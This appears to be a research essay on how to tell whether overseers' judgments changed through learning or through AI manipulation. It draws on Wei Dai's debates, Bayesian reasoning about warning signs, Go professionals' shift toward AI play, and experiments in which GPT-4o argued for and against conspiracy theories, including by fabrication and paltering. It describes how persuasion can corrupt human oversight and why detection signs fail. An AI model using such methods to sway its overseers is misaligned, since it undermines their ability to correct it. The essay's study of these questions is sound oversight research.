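# Telling manipulation from learning when overseers' judgments change after exposure to AI

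## Why a changed verdict is hard to read

AI developers rely on judgments of their systems' work to decide what to release and how to train the systems further. An overseer, either a person or another model, reads what a system has produced and approves it, rejects it, calls it true or false, or grades it. Each recorded judgment on one case is a verdict. Overseers also read the systems' own arguments, and after enough reading their verdicts may change.

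Suppose an overseer reviews an AI system that answers customers' questions for an insurance company. In January she rejects a reply that truthfully told a customer his policy did not cover a flooded cellar but left out that he could claim under another clause. She notes that the omission was dishonest. In June she approves a reply with the same kind of omission in a matching case about a burst pipe. Between the two reviews, she has read several hundred of the system's explanations of its own conduct. In many of them, the system argues that an assistant owes customers true answers to the questions they ask and nothing more.

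Perhaps the overseer used to lump lying together with not volunteering information, and because of the arguments she learned a distinction that she would now defend to anyone. Or a poor argument, repeated often enough, may have dulled her to an omission that costs a customer money. The log would show the same two lines in either case.

Exposure is contact with an AI system's arguments, advice or outputs that could change an overseer's later verdicts. If exposure changes her judgment, the change is genuine learning when it makes her judgment better and corruption when it makes it worse, whether or not anyone intended it. Manipulation is influence that works other than by giving a person good reasons, whatever the result. Accounts differ on whether the manipulator must intend it or hide it. Manipulation can occur without corruption, as when someone tricks a friend into a correct belief, and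 corruption can occur without manipulation, as when someone sincerely argues a friend into a false one.

Rational persuasion is hard to tell from manipulation even when the AI's arguments are available. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats both as kinds of persuasion and warns that there may be no bright line between them, giving the selective use of facts as an example. The insurance system's explanations could easily be selective in this way, with every sentence true but the awkward considerations left out. A log of verdicts records only the results, so it is mainly evidence about corruption. Whether there was also manipulation depends on what the AI wrote.

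### Dai's problem and the replies to it

Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of AI safety, compared human values to machine-learning systems. These systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make them err, and under distributional shift, when inputs stop resembling the training data. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are free of either weakness, and he pointed out that even an AI with only good intentions could trigger both. It could put people in novel situations faster than their moral development can follow, offer them things that some part of their motivation cannot resist, or answer their moral questions with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises a similar worry that the bigger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still lack the philosophical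 competence to keep persuasive systems from harming the way they reflect.

Dai's other concern was deliberate attack, which he thought was easier than defense. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired view, and that measure is simple enough for a machine to learn to do well on it. A defender has no such measure, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or discussion. Refusing all outside contact would keep manipulation out, but it would mean avoiding other people too, since they might be relaying an AI's message, and it would stunt the person's moral development. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems have already out-persuaded expert humans in experiments, though a persuasive argument may also be sound.

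In the comments, Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in very unfamiliar circumstances. But he thought people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, which should let them notice when an input is suspect. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that a person feels confused when they disagree. But Dai argued that both can err in the same direction, or that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai also doubted that a safeguard that mostly works against other humans would work against a stronger optimiser.

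Paul Christiano, whose work on training AI systems relies on human overseers, asked what the analogy with security flaws in machine-learning systems adds. He took it as agreed that some inputs lead people to behave badly by standards they would themselves endorse. But he thought the details of the problem and the possible solutions differ a good deal from the machine-learning case. He supported work on the problem and described his disagreement with Dai as mild, concerning how important and tractable it is relative to other problems. Dai answered that the analogy had changed his estimate of the problem's size. He had thought of human judgment as sound, with a few flaws that show up in rare cases. He now thought it sensible only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs, and bad outside it.

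Dai's view has changed little since. His November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he wrote that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it reaches right answers, and that this may take at least several decades. But he has also said he would love to see empirical evidence of how much of a problem these human weaknesses are, and verdicts collected over time are one place to look for it.

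### Four signs

A sign is a pattern in verdicts over time that someone offers as evidence of corruption rather than learning. There are four to consider:

1. Drift: the overseer's verdicts move towards the side the AI argued.
2. Concentration: the change falls mostly on cases the AI discussed, and verdicts on other cases stay about where they were.
3. Lost accuracy: the overseer does worse than before on checkable items, which are cases whose correct answers people know independently of the overseer and of the AI.
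4. Failed reproduction: independent reflection, meaning further thought about the same cases by the overseer or by others without the AI's arguments, does not lead to the changed verdicts.

We would expect an overseer who gives in to pressure from an AI to drift towards its view. But an overseer who learns from the AI will also move towards its view if the AI is right.

Probability theory offers a sharper form of the suspicion. A person who weighs evidence properly cannot expect her own opinion to move in a particular direction. If she averages the opinions she might hold after hearing an argument, weighting each by its probability, she gets the opinion she holds now:

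expected later probability = present probability

An overseer who expects an argument to convince her should already be partly convinced. If her judgments keep moving towards one side, she may therefore have failed to allow for her source's slant, or that side may be correct. This principle limits what she can predict from what she knows, but someone who knows more can often predict her changes quite well, as a teacher can predict that a class will reach the right answer.

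Christiano and Dai ran into the same difficulty in a later exchange. Dai imagined an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy but aims throughout at one conclusion. Christiano proposed a simple model in which the attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and sends whichever will move the listener furthest towards the conclusion. An equally capable defender can see which way the message pushes but not which messages the attacker discarded, so it cannot tell whether the conclusion is getting more support than honest discussion would give it. Christiano expected the defender to notice after a few rounds that the errors leaned one way. But noticing this requires someone who can recognise the errors, and Dai worried about philosophical errors that neither the listener nor the listener's own AI can detect.

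A change in judgment that is concentrated in one topic looks suspicious because good reasons usually generalise. If the AI only ever discussed water damage, and the insurance overseer now accepts omissions about water damage but still rejects the same omissions about theft, she has probably picked up a habit rather than a principle. But learning is often just as local. A doctor who reads up on kidney disease changes her mind about kidney patients, and her reading gives her no reason to change her views on broken wrists. Corruption can also spread widely if the overseer absorbs a bad general principle, and then her changed judgments won't be concentrated in one topic.

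Lost accuracy seems to be the sign most directly connected to corruption, since corruption makes judgment worse and items with known answers measure how good it is. But learning can also lower the score for a time, because people who have just grasped a new distinction tend to apply it where it does not belong. The score also depends on the mix of items. An overseer who has become readier to approve will lose accuracy on a set of mostly bad replies and gain accuracy on a set of mostly good ones, even if her ability to tell them apart has not changed. And items with known answers may be poor stand-ins for the contested cases, since someone can keep a perfect score on arithmetic while her views on honesty get worse.

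Failed reproduction is consistent with corruption, because a bad argument may convince only while the AI is there to press it. After a week alone with the facts of the two insurance cases, other reviewers, or the overseer herself, might go back to rejecting both. But failed reproduction is also consistent with learning, because teachers supply what people would not have found alone. Most students left alone for a week would not reproduce calculus. People also disagree about how far reflection deserves this role. Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter, cousin_it, countered that reflection is "divergent and unsafe" and that low-level instincts are the safety check, since someone may hold a grand theory that justifies killing a class of people and still feel instinctively that this is wrong. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong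 fairly often, but replied that instincts formed in a narrow range of situations deserve no trust outside it.

Treating a changed verdict as a sign of manipulation can also discourage people from voicing honest changes of mind. Dai once sketched a filter that would model what an uncorrupted person might naturally say and flag anything else. Uncorrupted people change their minds over time, so the filter would have to predict those changes too. If it predicted them badly, it would flag people for thinking something new, and they would learn to keep such thoughts to themselves.

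### How much a sign is worth

All four patterns can appear under both corruption and learning, so a pattern is evidence of corruption only to the extent that it is more likely under corruption than under learning. To judge that, we need to know how often it appears among overseers who learned, as well as among those who were corrupted.

Suppose, for example, that 100 overseers have changed their verdicts, and that exposure corrupted 20 of them and taught the other 80 something. Before anyone looks for signs, the probability that a given overseer is corrupted is 20%, which is called the prior. If a sign appears in 80% of corrupted overseers and 60% of learners, 16 corrupted overseers and 48 learners will show it. An overseer who shows it therefore has a 16 in 64 chance of being corrupted, or 25%, up from 20%. If a different sign appears in 70% of corrupted overseers and only 10% of learners,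 14 corrupted overseers and 8 learners will show it, so an overseer who does has a 14 in 22 chance of being corrupted, or about 64%. The second sign is more useful, even though it misses more of the corrupted overseers, because it is much rarer among learners.

The same calculation in odds is shorter:

odds of corruption after the sign = odds before × (probability of the sign under corruption ÷ probability of the sign under learning)

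A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the weak sign it is 80 ÷ 60, or four thirds, which raises the odds to 1 to 3. For the strong sign it is 7, which raises the odds to 7 to 4. A missing sign lowers the probability, which falls from 20% to about 8% if the strong sign does not appear.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and people who have thought about the matter start from very different ones. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant put the risk at well over 50% that bad ideas take people over and that people then have AIs lock those ideas in. Someone replied with a guess of 10% for failures of deliberation that the wisest living people could avoid and a further 10% for harder ones. Those figures concern the long-run future of humanity, but a gap of that size would matter just as much for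 a reviewer at an insurance company. With a prior of 50%, the weak sign gives a posterior of 57% and the strong one about 88%.

The ratios of several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs occur independently among corrupted overseers, and also among learners. Two such signs with a ratio of 7 each would give 49, and would raise the 20% prior to about 92%. Often the signs won't be independent. If an AI argued at length about one type of case and the overseer changed her mind about that type, drift and concentration both follow from the one event, and multiplying their ratios counts it twice. The odds should instead be multiplied by the ratio for the additional sign among overseers who already show the earlier one. Suppose that 13 of the 14 corrupted overseers with the strong sign also show a further sign, and that 6 of the 8 learners with the strong sign do. The further sign then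 raises the probability of corruption only from 64% to 13 in 19, or 68%. Signs can also depend on each other in ways that make the pair stronger evidence than the product of their ratios implies, so nobody can correct for the problem without data on how the signs occur together.

A third possibility is that the overseer has got worse at the job or stopped trying, without her verdicts shifting in any particular direction. She may be bored, or out of practice because the AI does the hard part. If relying on the AI caused her decline, the definition of corruption covers it, but no argument has won her over, and she needs practice or rest more than protection from persuasion. Her accuracy falls, and other people don't reach her verdicts on reflection, because there is no reasoning behind them.

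This can weaken a sign that looked strong. Suppose the invented group instead has 20 overseers whom an AI has talked into worse judgment, 60 who have learned and 20 who are bored, and that accuracy falls in 70% of the misled, 10% of the learners and 70% of the bored. Then 34 overseers show lost accuracy, but the AI's arguments misled only 14 of them, or 41%. The direction of the errors can help, because a careless overseer should wrongly approve and wrongly reject about equally often, while a misled one should err towards the AI's side. But if a rejection requires a written reason and an approval requires one click, a lazy overseer will also lean towards approval, which is usually the AI's side.

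Researchers can get real percentages only from cases where they know more than the verdicts show, and they already need some standard of good judgment to decide which of those overseers went wrong. Professional Go players who studied with AI programs began to choose moves closer to the AI's. Because the quality of a Go move can be analysed, researchers can use this case to test whether drift is a sign of corruption at all. They can also have an AI argue for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others, to test whether people follow the truth or only the AI. When an adviser is always wrong, every shift towards its advice is a mistake, so researchers can see what corruption looks like and compare it with learning.

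When people judge news with an accurate assistant for a month, researchers can test whether accuracy suffers even when the advice was good. This also tests whether lost accuracy can distinguish misled overseers from those who have lost the skill. Federal judges who took economics courses are closer to the insurance overseer, because most contested rulings have no answer key. Researchers can compare their decisions before and after the courses to test drift and concentration where only those two are easy to see. They can also use groups that reflect separately on one question to test whether independent reflection gives a stable answer to compare with. Language models allow the cleanest comparison, because researchers can save a copy of the overseer before the exposure and later give both versions the same cases.

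## Go professionals who moved towards the machine and played better

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, by four games to one. In February 2017 Leela became the first superhuman program that players could get and study with.

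A move in Go is a judgment under uncertainty, and archives preserve professionals' moves with their dates, so these records are close to a log of verdicts from before and after exposure to AI. Each game also has an outcome that no program decides. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the rules are deterministic and the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. Professionals may not consult a program during a match, so their moves show what they took away from their study. Unlike the insurance overseer, they are not given arguments. A Go program displays a few candidate moves with an estimated probability of winning for each, and the player has to work out the reasons.

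### How much better the moves became

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position they had KataGo, a program of superhuman strength, choose its own move. They then compared KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning after that move with its estimate after the move the professional actually played:

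decision quality = 100% − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the player scores 97%. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of each game and allowed for differences between players. Scores stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then climbed after 2016 and 2017.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the archive. The earlier that move came, the more novel they considered the game. Novel moves had been coming later as the archive grew, but after 2016 they came sharply earlier. They also improved, from about 0.61 points below familiar moves before the programs to only about 0.09 below afterwards. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* says that novel moves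 overtook familiar ones, but in the regression they still scored slightly lower.

Players could have raised their scores by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's own choice, the remaining moves still showed the rise. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and players could rarely have memorised answers to those positions, since 99% of games have left every recorded sequence by move 21. Players' replies just after an opponent first departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would run out, had improved too. Finally, the rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, dated just before the programs' arrival so that a copied machine move would no longer count as new.

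These tests make it unlikely that memorised sequences explain the whole rise, but they don't rule out looser copying. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or the first choice of another program the player used at home. A player can also pick up a program's general preferences without memorising anything.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the years around Leela's release. They used a program called Leela Zero to score the first thirty moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before the release, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards, this gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Serious errors, which lowered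 the chance of winning by 10 points or more, became about a third less common.

Choi and colleagues had no record of who studied with a program or for how long, so they compared groups that probably differed in how much they used the programs. Players younger than the median age of about 27 gained between 0.20 and 0.27 points more than older players. Chinese and Korean professionals gained more than Japanese ones, who had less exposure to the programs. DeepMind held no AlphaGo match in Japan, and an expert told the researchers that the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which partly explains why they took up the programs more slowly. The researchers also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals, which counts against the idea that players simply practised more. Older and Japanese players used the programs too, so the group comparisons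 have no clean control group, and the differences probably understate the programs' effect.

### Drift and concentration in a profession that was learning

After Leela's release, professionals more often played the move that Leela Zero rated best. The increase was larger among young players, by 3.1 percentage points for the top-rated move, 2.5 for any of the top three and 1.8 for any of the top five. Simple copying would also produce this pattern, in which the difference is greatest for the top-rated move.

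Standard corner patterns show the same thing on a larger scale. Players have refined these opening sequences over centuries because they leave both sides about equally placed. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, followed the first eight moves in a corner through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The old favourites quickly fell out of use. The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before 2017, but it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns had stayed between 8% and 13% for some fifteen years, then rose to as much as 37%. The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth.

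How much variety Go has lost depends on which moves one examines. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. But Beheim concentrated on the first two moves. Players can keep starting in the same places while changing how they play the corners afterwards, so the two results are compatible.

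Professionals also seem to have taken on some of the programs' style, leaving more fights unsettled. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures tension, roughly how much the fate of each group of stones depends on unsettled fights elsewhere on the board. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose towards the level of strong programs, with a peak in 2016 to 2019. Across the ranks from beginner to expert, tension falls as players get stronger, so general improvement should have lowered it. However, the rise began around 2008, when programs were still weaker than professionals, so some of it may have nothing to do with AI.

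Choi and colleagues also found that the effect was largest in the first thirty moves, where the young players' additional gain was 0.203 points, compared with 0.050 over the first 180. They attribute this to uncertainty, which is greatest when the board is nearly empty and a program can do most to reduce it. Openings also recur from game to game, so studying them at home is useful. An official of the Korean Go association told the Korean newspaper 세계일보 (*프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*) that humans cannot follow a program's line all the way and often leave it when a fight breaks out in the centre, after which they have to think for themselves.

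The change was concentrated, but it extended beyond what players had studied, since moves 21 to 50 improved even in positions that were new to everyone. This is some evidence of understanding, though experiments on conspiracy beliefs test more directly whether a change spreads to topics that weren't discussed. Choi and colleagues also found the greatest improvement when two young players met. They took this as further support for learning from AI, because each player faced an opponent who played more like the program. This result is harder to interpret, because two players who had prepared the same sequences would also follow them for longer.

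An auditor who relied on drift and concentration would have suspected the whole profession of corruption just when, by the programs' scores, it was learning fastest. Suppose that 90% of the professionals who learned from the programs drifted towards them. This figure is invented, because the studies report averages and not the share of players who drifted. Even if every corrupted overseer drifts, the likelihood ratio is then at most 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.1, so observing drift would raise a 20% prior probability of corruption to only 22%. Drift would be stronger evidence if the adviser were often wrong, because people who learned well would have less reason to move towards it, so the auditor needs to know how good the AI is before she can judge how much the drift tells her.

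### When the teacher does the grading

All of this assumes that the professionals got better, and so far the only evidence for that comes from programs of the same kind they trained with. Choi and colleagues scored each move by how far it fell short of Leela Zero's best move, so each additional match with the program improves a player's average score whether or not the move is good. The Korean national team trained with Leela Zero itself. More agreement with the program supports the claim that players learned from it, but it isn't separate evidence that what they learned was right.

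If a Go program wrongly rated some corner pattern highly, professionals who studied with it would adopt the pattern, and researchers who later scored their games with the same program would see quality rise from the month of its release. The graph would look much like the real one. Grading with a second program helps only if that program does not share the mistake, and KataGo and Leela Zero may share some because both learned largely by playing against themselves. Researchers later found that strong Go programs have blind spots, so a move can be unsound even when a program rates it highly.

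Players followed authority before there were programs to follow. Beheim reports that in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called one reply in a certain opening poor. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. If someone had graded professionals by how well their moves matched Go Seigen's opinions, their grades would have risen that year.

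A subtler problem is that the win rates estimate how the game would go if a program continued it, when in fact a human has to. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, his estimated chance of winning the first game briefly exceeded 99% before he made a critical error and lost. A move that leads to a complicated position may be best for a program but a poor choice for a person who can't handle the complications. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs' rates seem to stay low. So professionals could earn higher scores for an opening style that hurts their play forty moves later. A rise in the average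 score also doesn't show whether players have become better at telling good moves from bad ones (sensitivity) or readier to play moves of one kind (response criterion).

Still, the programs' standard is much more than taste. The programs beat the best humans under rules that neither side chose, and AlphaGo's successors learned the game without human examples. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* gives another reason to trust them. Its opening pages describe a replay of human matches from the last 300 years, in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same moves as the humans increasingly often in later matches. For nearly all of that time, players had no program to copy. If they moved towards the machine's choices while only trying to beat each other, those choices probably have something to do with winning.

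### What wins and losses can add

Wins and losses don't depend on a program's evaluation of moves, but they are of little use for detecting an improvement shared by all professionals. Each game between two professionals has one winner and one loser, so their average win rate is 50% however well they play. Player ratings have the same limitation because they are based on players' results against each other.

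Results become informative when some players learn earlier or more than others. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost five private games to AlphaGo some months before Lee Sedol's match. He said the experience made him see the game completely differently, and Scientific American recounts that his world ranking then shot up. His rise is informative because his rivals had not had the same experience, but he is only one player.

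In a larger comparison by Choi and colleagues, younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. In a regression that controlled for rankings and individual players, the gain was 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for just under a fifth of that gain. The rest may reflect better play later in the game, or young players maturing while older ones declined.

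They also checked the program's scores against real results. When a player's average opening move scored one point higher, the player was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to win. This is the most useful number in the study for judging the graders, because it connects a program's scores with an outcome the program did not decide. Multiplying 2.6 by the average gain of 0.756 gives about two extra wins in a hundred games against an equal opponent who had not improved. The estimate is rough, because a player who opens well on a given day may just be playing well that day. But it supports calling the change an improvement, though a smaller one than a 30% reduction in lost winning probability might suggest.

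Another way to measure improvement is to use an opponent who did not learn alongside everyone else. Shin Jin-seo won his series against KataGo by two games to one, but he received a handicap, and he said beforehand that no human can currently win an even game. Lee Sedol won one of his five even games in 2016 against a different and weaker program, so the two results can't be compared. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that Lee has called the gap between himself and Shin one of heaven and earth. His opinion carries weight, though he too may have formed it with the help of the programs. A saved program of about professional strength would be a better yardstick because its strength would not change. If professionals played it every year, a rising win rate would show that they had improved, provided they had not just learned that program's weaknesses.

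The convergence on a few patterns makes such checks harder, because researchers can use game results to compare an old pattern with a new one only while some people still play the old one. After Go Seigen's verdict, professionals stopped playing games that might have shown he was wrong. Independent study is disappearing too. Shin Jin-seo has said that the programs made the old habit of replaying and discussing games with other players almost meaningless, and 세계일보 reports that a long-established study group of Korean professionals has lost its role. Few professionals now work on openings without a program, so there is little evidence of which new moves humans would have found on their own.

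## Conversations for and against the same conspiracy theories

Go programs recommend the moves they rate highest, so the play of professionals who studied with them can't show how readily they would have followed deliberately bad advice. Testing that requires an adviser that argues both sides. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 3,996 participants in total.

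Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI tool summarised it in a sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Afterwards the participant rated the same sentence again. Using only unsure people let the researchers compare the two kinds of argument on similar participants, which they could not have done by arguing against the theory with committed believers and for it with committed sceptics.

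In the first study, 1,092 people talked with a version of the model that lacked its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for one. The difference in size was not statistically significant. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the AI described supposedly classified documents and laboratory tests that had found metals in the air. The participant wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help bring about change.

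### Truth advantage

An adviser's truth advantage is the extent to which it moves people further when it argues for a true claim than when it argues for a false one:

truth advantage = shift towards the AI's side when that side is true − shift towards the AI's side when that side is false

If all the conspiracy theories were false, the truth advantage in the first study is the 12.1-point fall in belief when the AI argued against them minus the 13.6-point rise when it argued for them, or −1.5 points. People therefore moved slightly further toward the falsehood. The confidence intervals around the two shifts imply a margin of about 2.5 points either way, so the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +1, which allows for a small truth advantage but not a large one. In the second study, which used the standard model with its safeguards in place, belief fell by 12.9 points or rose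 by 11.9. That is a truth advantage of +1.0, which was not significant either.

This calculation depends on the sides being labelled correctly. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracy theories are true, and participants chose their own. Suppose that 10% of the chosen theories were true. For those theories, the AI that argued in favour was on the true side, so any advantage it had would be subtracted from the measured truth advantage instead of added to it. If people responded to true and false arguments about these theories as they did elsewhere, the measured advantage would be 90% − 10% = 80% of the real one, and a real advantage of 5 points would be measured as 4. Mislabelling therefore makes a truth advantage look smaller, but it would have to affect more than half of the theories to make the advantage look negative.

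The result also varied by topic. On the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, people moved 26.0 points towards the true side and about 19.2 towards the false one. On Covid-19 theories, they moved 17.5 points towards the true side and 20.5 towards the false one. Only 43 people discussed the first topic and 101 the second, so the difference between topics could easily be due to chance.

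Choosing people who were unsure may also have kept the truth advantage small, because they had little knowledge to check the arguments against. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the truth advantage on reasoning puzzles was about 1 point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. An overseer who knows her field well might resist false arguments better than these unsure participants did.

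### What drift measures

Unlike the Go programs, this adviser was wrong about half the time, so changes in participants' judgments should have been more informative. But participants followed the good and bad advice about equally.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that 70% of the people in each arm moved at least 5 points towards the AI's side. The likelihood ratio is then 70 ÷ 70, or 1, so observing the movement does not change the probability of corruption. The auditor would know that the AI had influenced these people but not whether it had made their judgment better or worse.

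With both arms, researchers can separate the size of the AI's influence from how far that influence depended on the truth. In the first study, the average of the two shifts, about 12.9 points, measures the size, and the difference between them, −1.5 points, measures the dependence on truth. A single arm gives only one number, which mixes the two.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because people in the two arms are then alike, on average, in what they believed beforehand and in the theories they chose. In ordinary use, an AI argues for whichever side its training favours, perhaps because the evidence is better there or because its developer profits from that side. If overseers then change their judgments more in some cases than in others, the cause could be the truth of the claim or anything else that differs between the cases.

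The insurance company could run the same experiment. Its system would argue to half the reviewers that leaving out the other clause was acceptable, and to the other half that it was dishonest. Suppose the first group moved 12 points towards "acceptable" and the second moved 14 points towards "dishonest". The company would learn that its reviewers are easy to move, by 13 points on average. But it couldn't tell whether the 2-point gap was a truth advantage or the reverse, because nobody has settled which side is right. It could instead run the experiment on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a policy covers flooded cellars, and apply the result to the contested cases. That would assume reviewers resist bad arguments about honesty as well as they resist bad arguments about policy wording.

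### Where the two arms differed

The average shifts were similar, but very large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first study, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. Random assignment gave each person an even chance of hearing either case, so about 30% of the people who moved that far had talked to the misleading AI. A very large shift was therefore modest evidence of learning. Small shifts were more common among people who heard the case in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while the debunking AI persuaded fewer people but more completely.

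The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and the limits of the scale may explain part of it. The average starting belief in the debunking arm was about 55 out of 100, which left 55 points of room to fall but only 45 to rise.

The third study found a bigger difference. It used the standard model again but told it to persuade with only accurate and truthful arguments. Under this instruction, the AI lost more than half of its effect when it argued for conspiracy theories, but little when it argued against them.

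| Study | Average fall when the AI argued against the theory | Average rise when it argued for the theory | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: usual safeguards absent | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| 2: standard model | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| 3: standard model, truthful arguments only | 11.2 | 4.8 | +6.4 |

Part of the gain came from the AI changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not really do so. Often it began in favour but ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Without them, the average rise in belief works out at about 8 points. When Costello and colleagues compared only theories that the AI was willing to argue both ways, the truth advantage was 3.2 points, half the original 6.4.

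The other half probably arises because false theories have little good evidence to support them, so an AI that can't make things up has less to argue from. Both halves could arise without participants getting better at spotting bad arguments. An overseer can therefore show a sizable truth advantage with one adviser and none with another, so a company that measured it once would have to measure it again after changing the AI's instructions.

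Belief in the theories still rose with the instruction in place. Even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The AI can stress suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, so a fact-checker going claim by claim would find little to correct.

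### Correction, sharing and ratings

After the second belief rating, the researchers told people in the pro-conspiracy arm that the AI had misled them. Another AI session then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, ending below its starting level in both.

Belief fell below its starting point after the correction, which is encouraging for anyone who has to repair the damage but is weak support for treating reversal as a sign of corruption. Cancelling the false claims should only have returned belief to where it started, so the further drop suggests that the correction also worked as a debunking conversation. People who had just heard that an AI deceived them had an extra reason to reject what it told them. The correction also differs from independent reflection, because an AI supplied the counterarguments.

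Before treating reversal as a sign of manipulation, we need to know whether people who learned something true can be argued out of it just as easily. The first three studies can't show this because only the misled participants received a correction. In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues included corrections in both arms, as this comparison requires. It is also hard to compare how long changed beliefs last. In a 2024 debunking study, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs was still there two months later, but the researchers corrected the misled participants' false beliefs within minutes, so we can't tell how long those would have lasted.

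A slider rating may also have little to do with what a person later does. Costello and colleagues also used mock social media posts, and earlier research has linked people's stated willingness to share news with what they actually share. But sharing has the same limitation as belief. Someone who becomes more willing to share posts that favour the AI's side has again drifted, and an auditor still has to know which posts are true.

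Asking people to rate the conversations doesn't help much in telling manipulation from learning. In the first study, participants rated the strength of the misleading AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI's. They also reported learning more new information from the misleading AI and found it more collaborative. Their trust in generative AI rose in both arms, but more after the misleading conversations. They judged the two AIs about equally unbiased. The second study gave similar results. Costello and colleagues suggest that people received the misleading AI better because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them.

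An auditor who relied on these ratings would have trusted the wrong conversations. She couldn't correct for this by treating high ratings as a warning, because ratings pooled over all four studies favoured the debunking AI. If overseers at the insurance company call the system's explanations excellent, that is some evidence that they liked them but very little evidence that the explanations were sound.

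### Spread to theories nobody discussed

If broad changes in belief indicated learning and narrow ones indicated corruption, we would expect the people who talked with the misleading AI to have changed their minds only about the theory they discussed.

Participants also filled in a fifteen-item questionnaire about conspiracies in general before and after the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that belief in theories that had not come up in the conversation rose after the AI argued for a conspiracy and fell after it argued against one.

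This makes sense if people reason from their new beliefs. Someone who comes to believe that the government hid the truth about one event has a reason to suspect that it hides other things. That inference is reasonable even though its premise is false. Corruption can therefore spread through the same kind of reasoning as learning, and a single false fact may be enough to start it.

Concentration would still be useful, despite this finding, if learning carried over to other topics more than corruption did. It is hard to say how much of the original change carried over, because the average changes on the questionnaire were small and its items were more general than the theories people had discussed. To find out, researchers would have to measure the change on the discussed theory and on closely matched undiscussed ones, and compare the proportion that carried over between the two arms.

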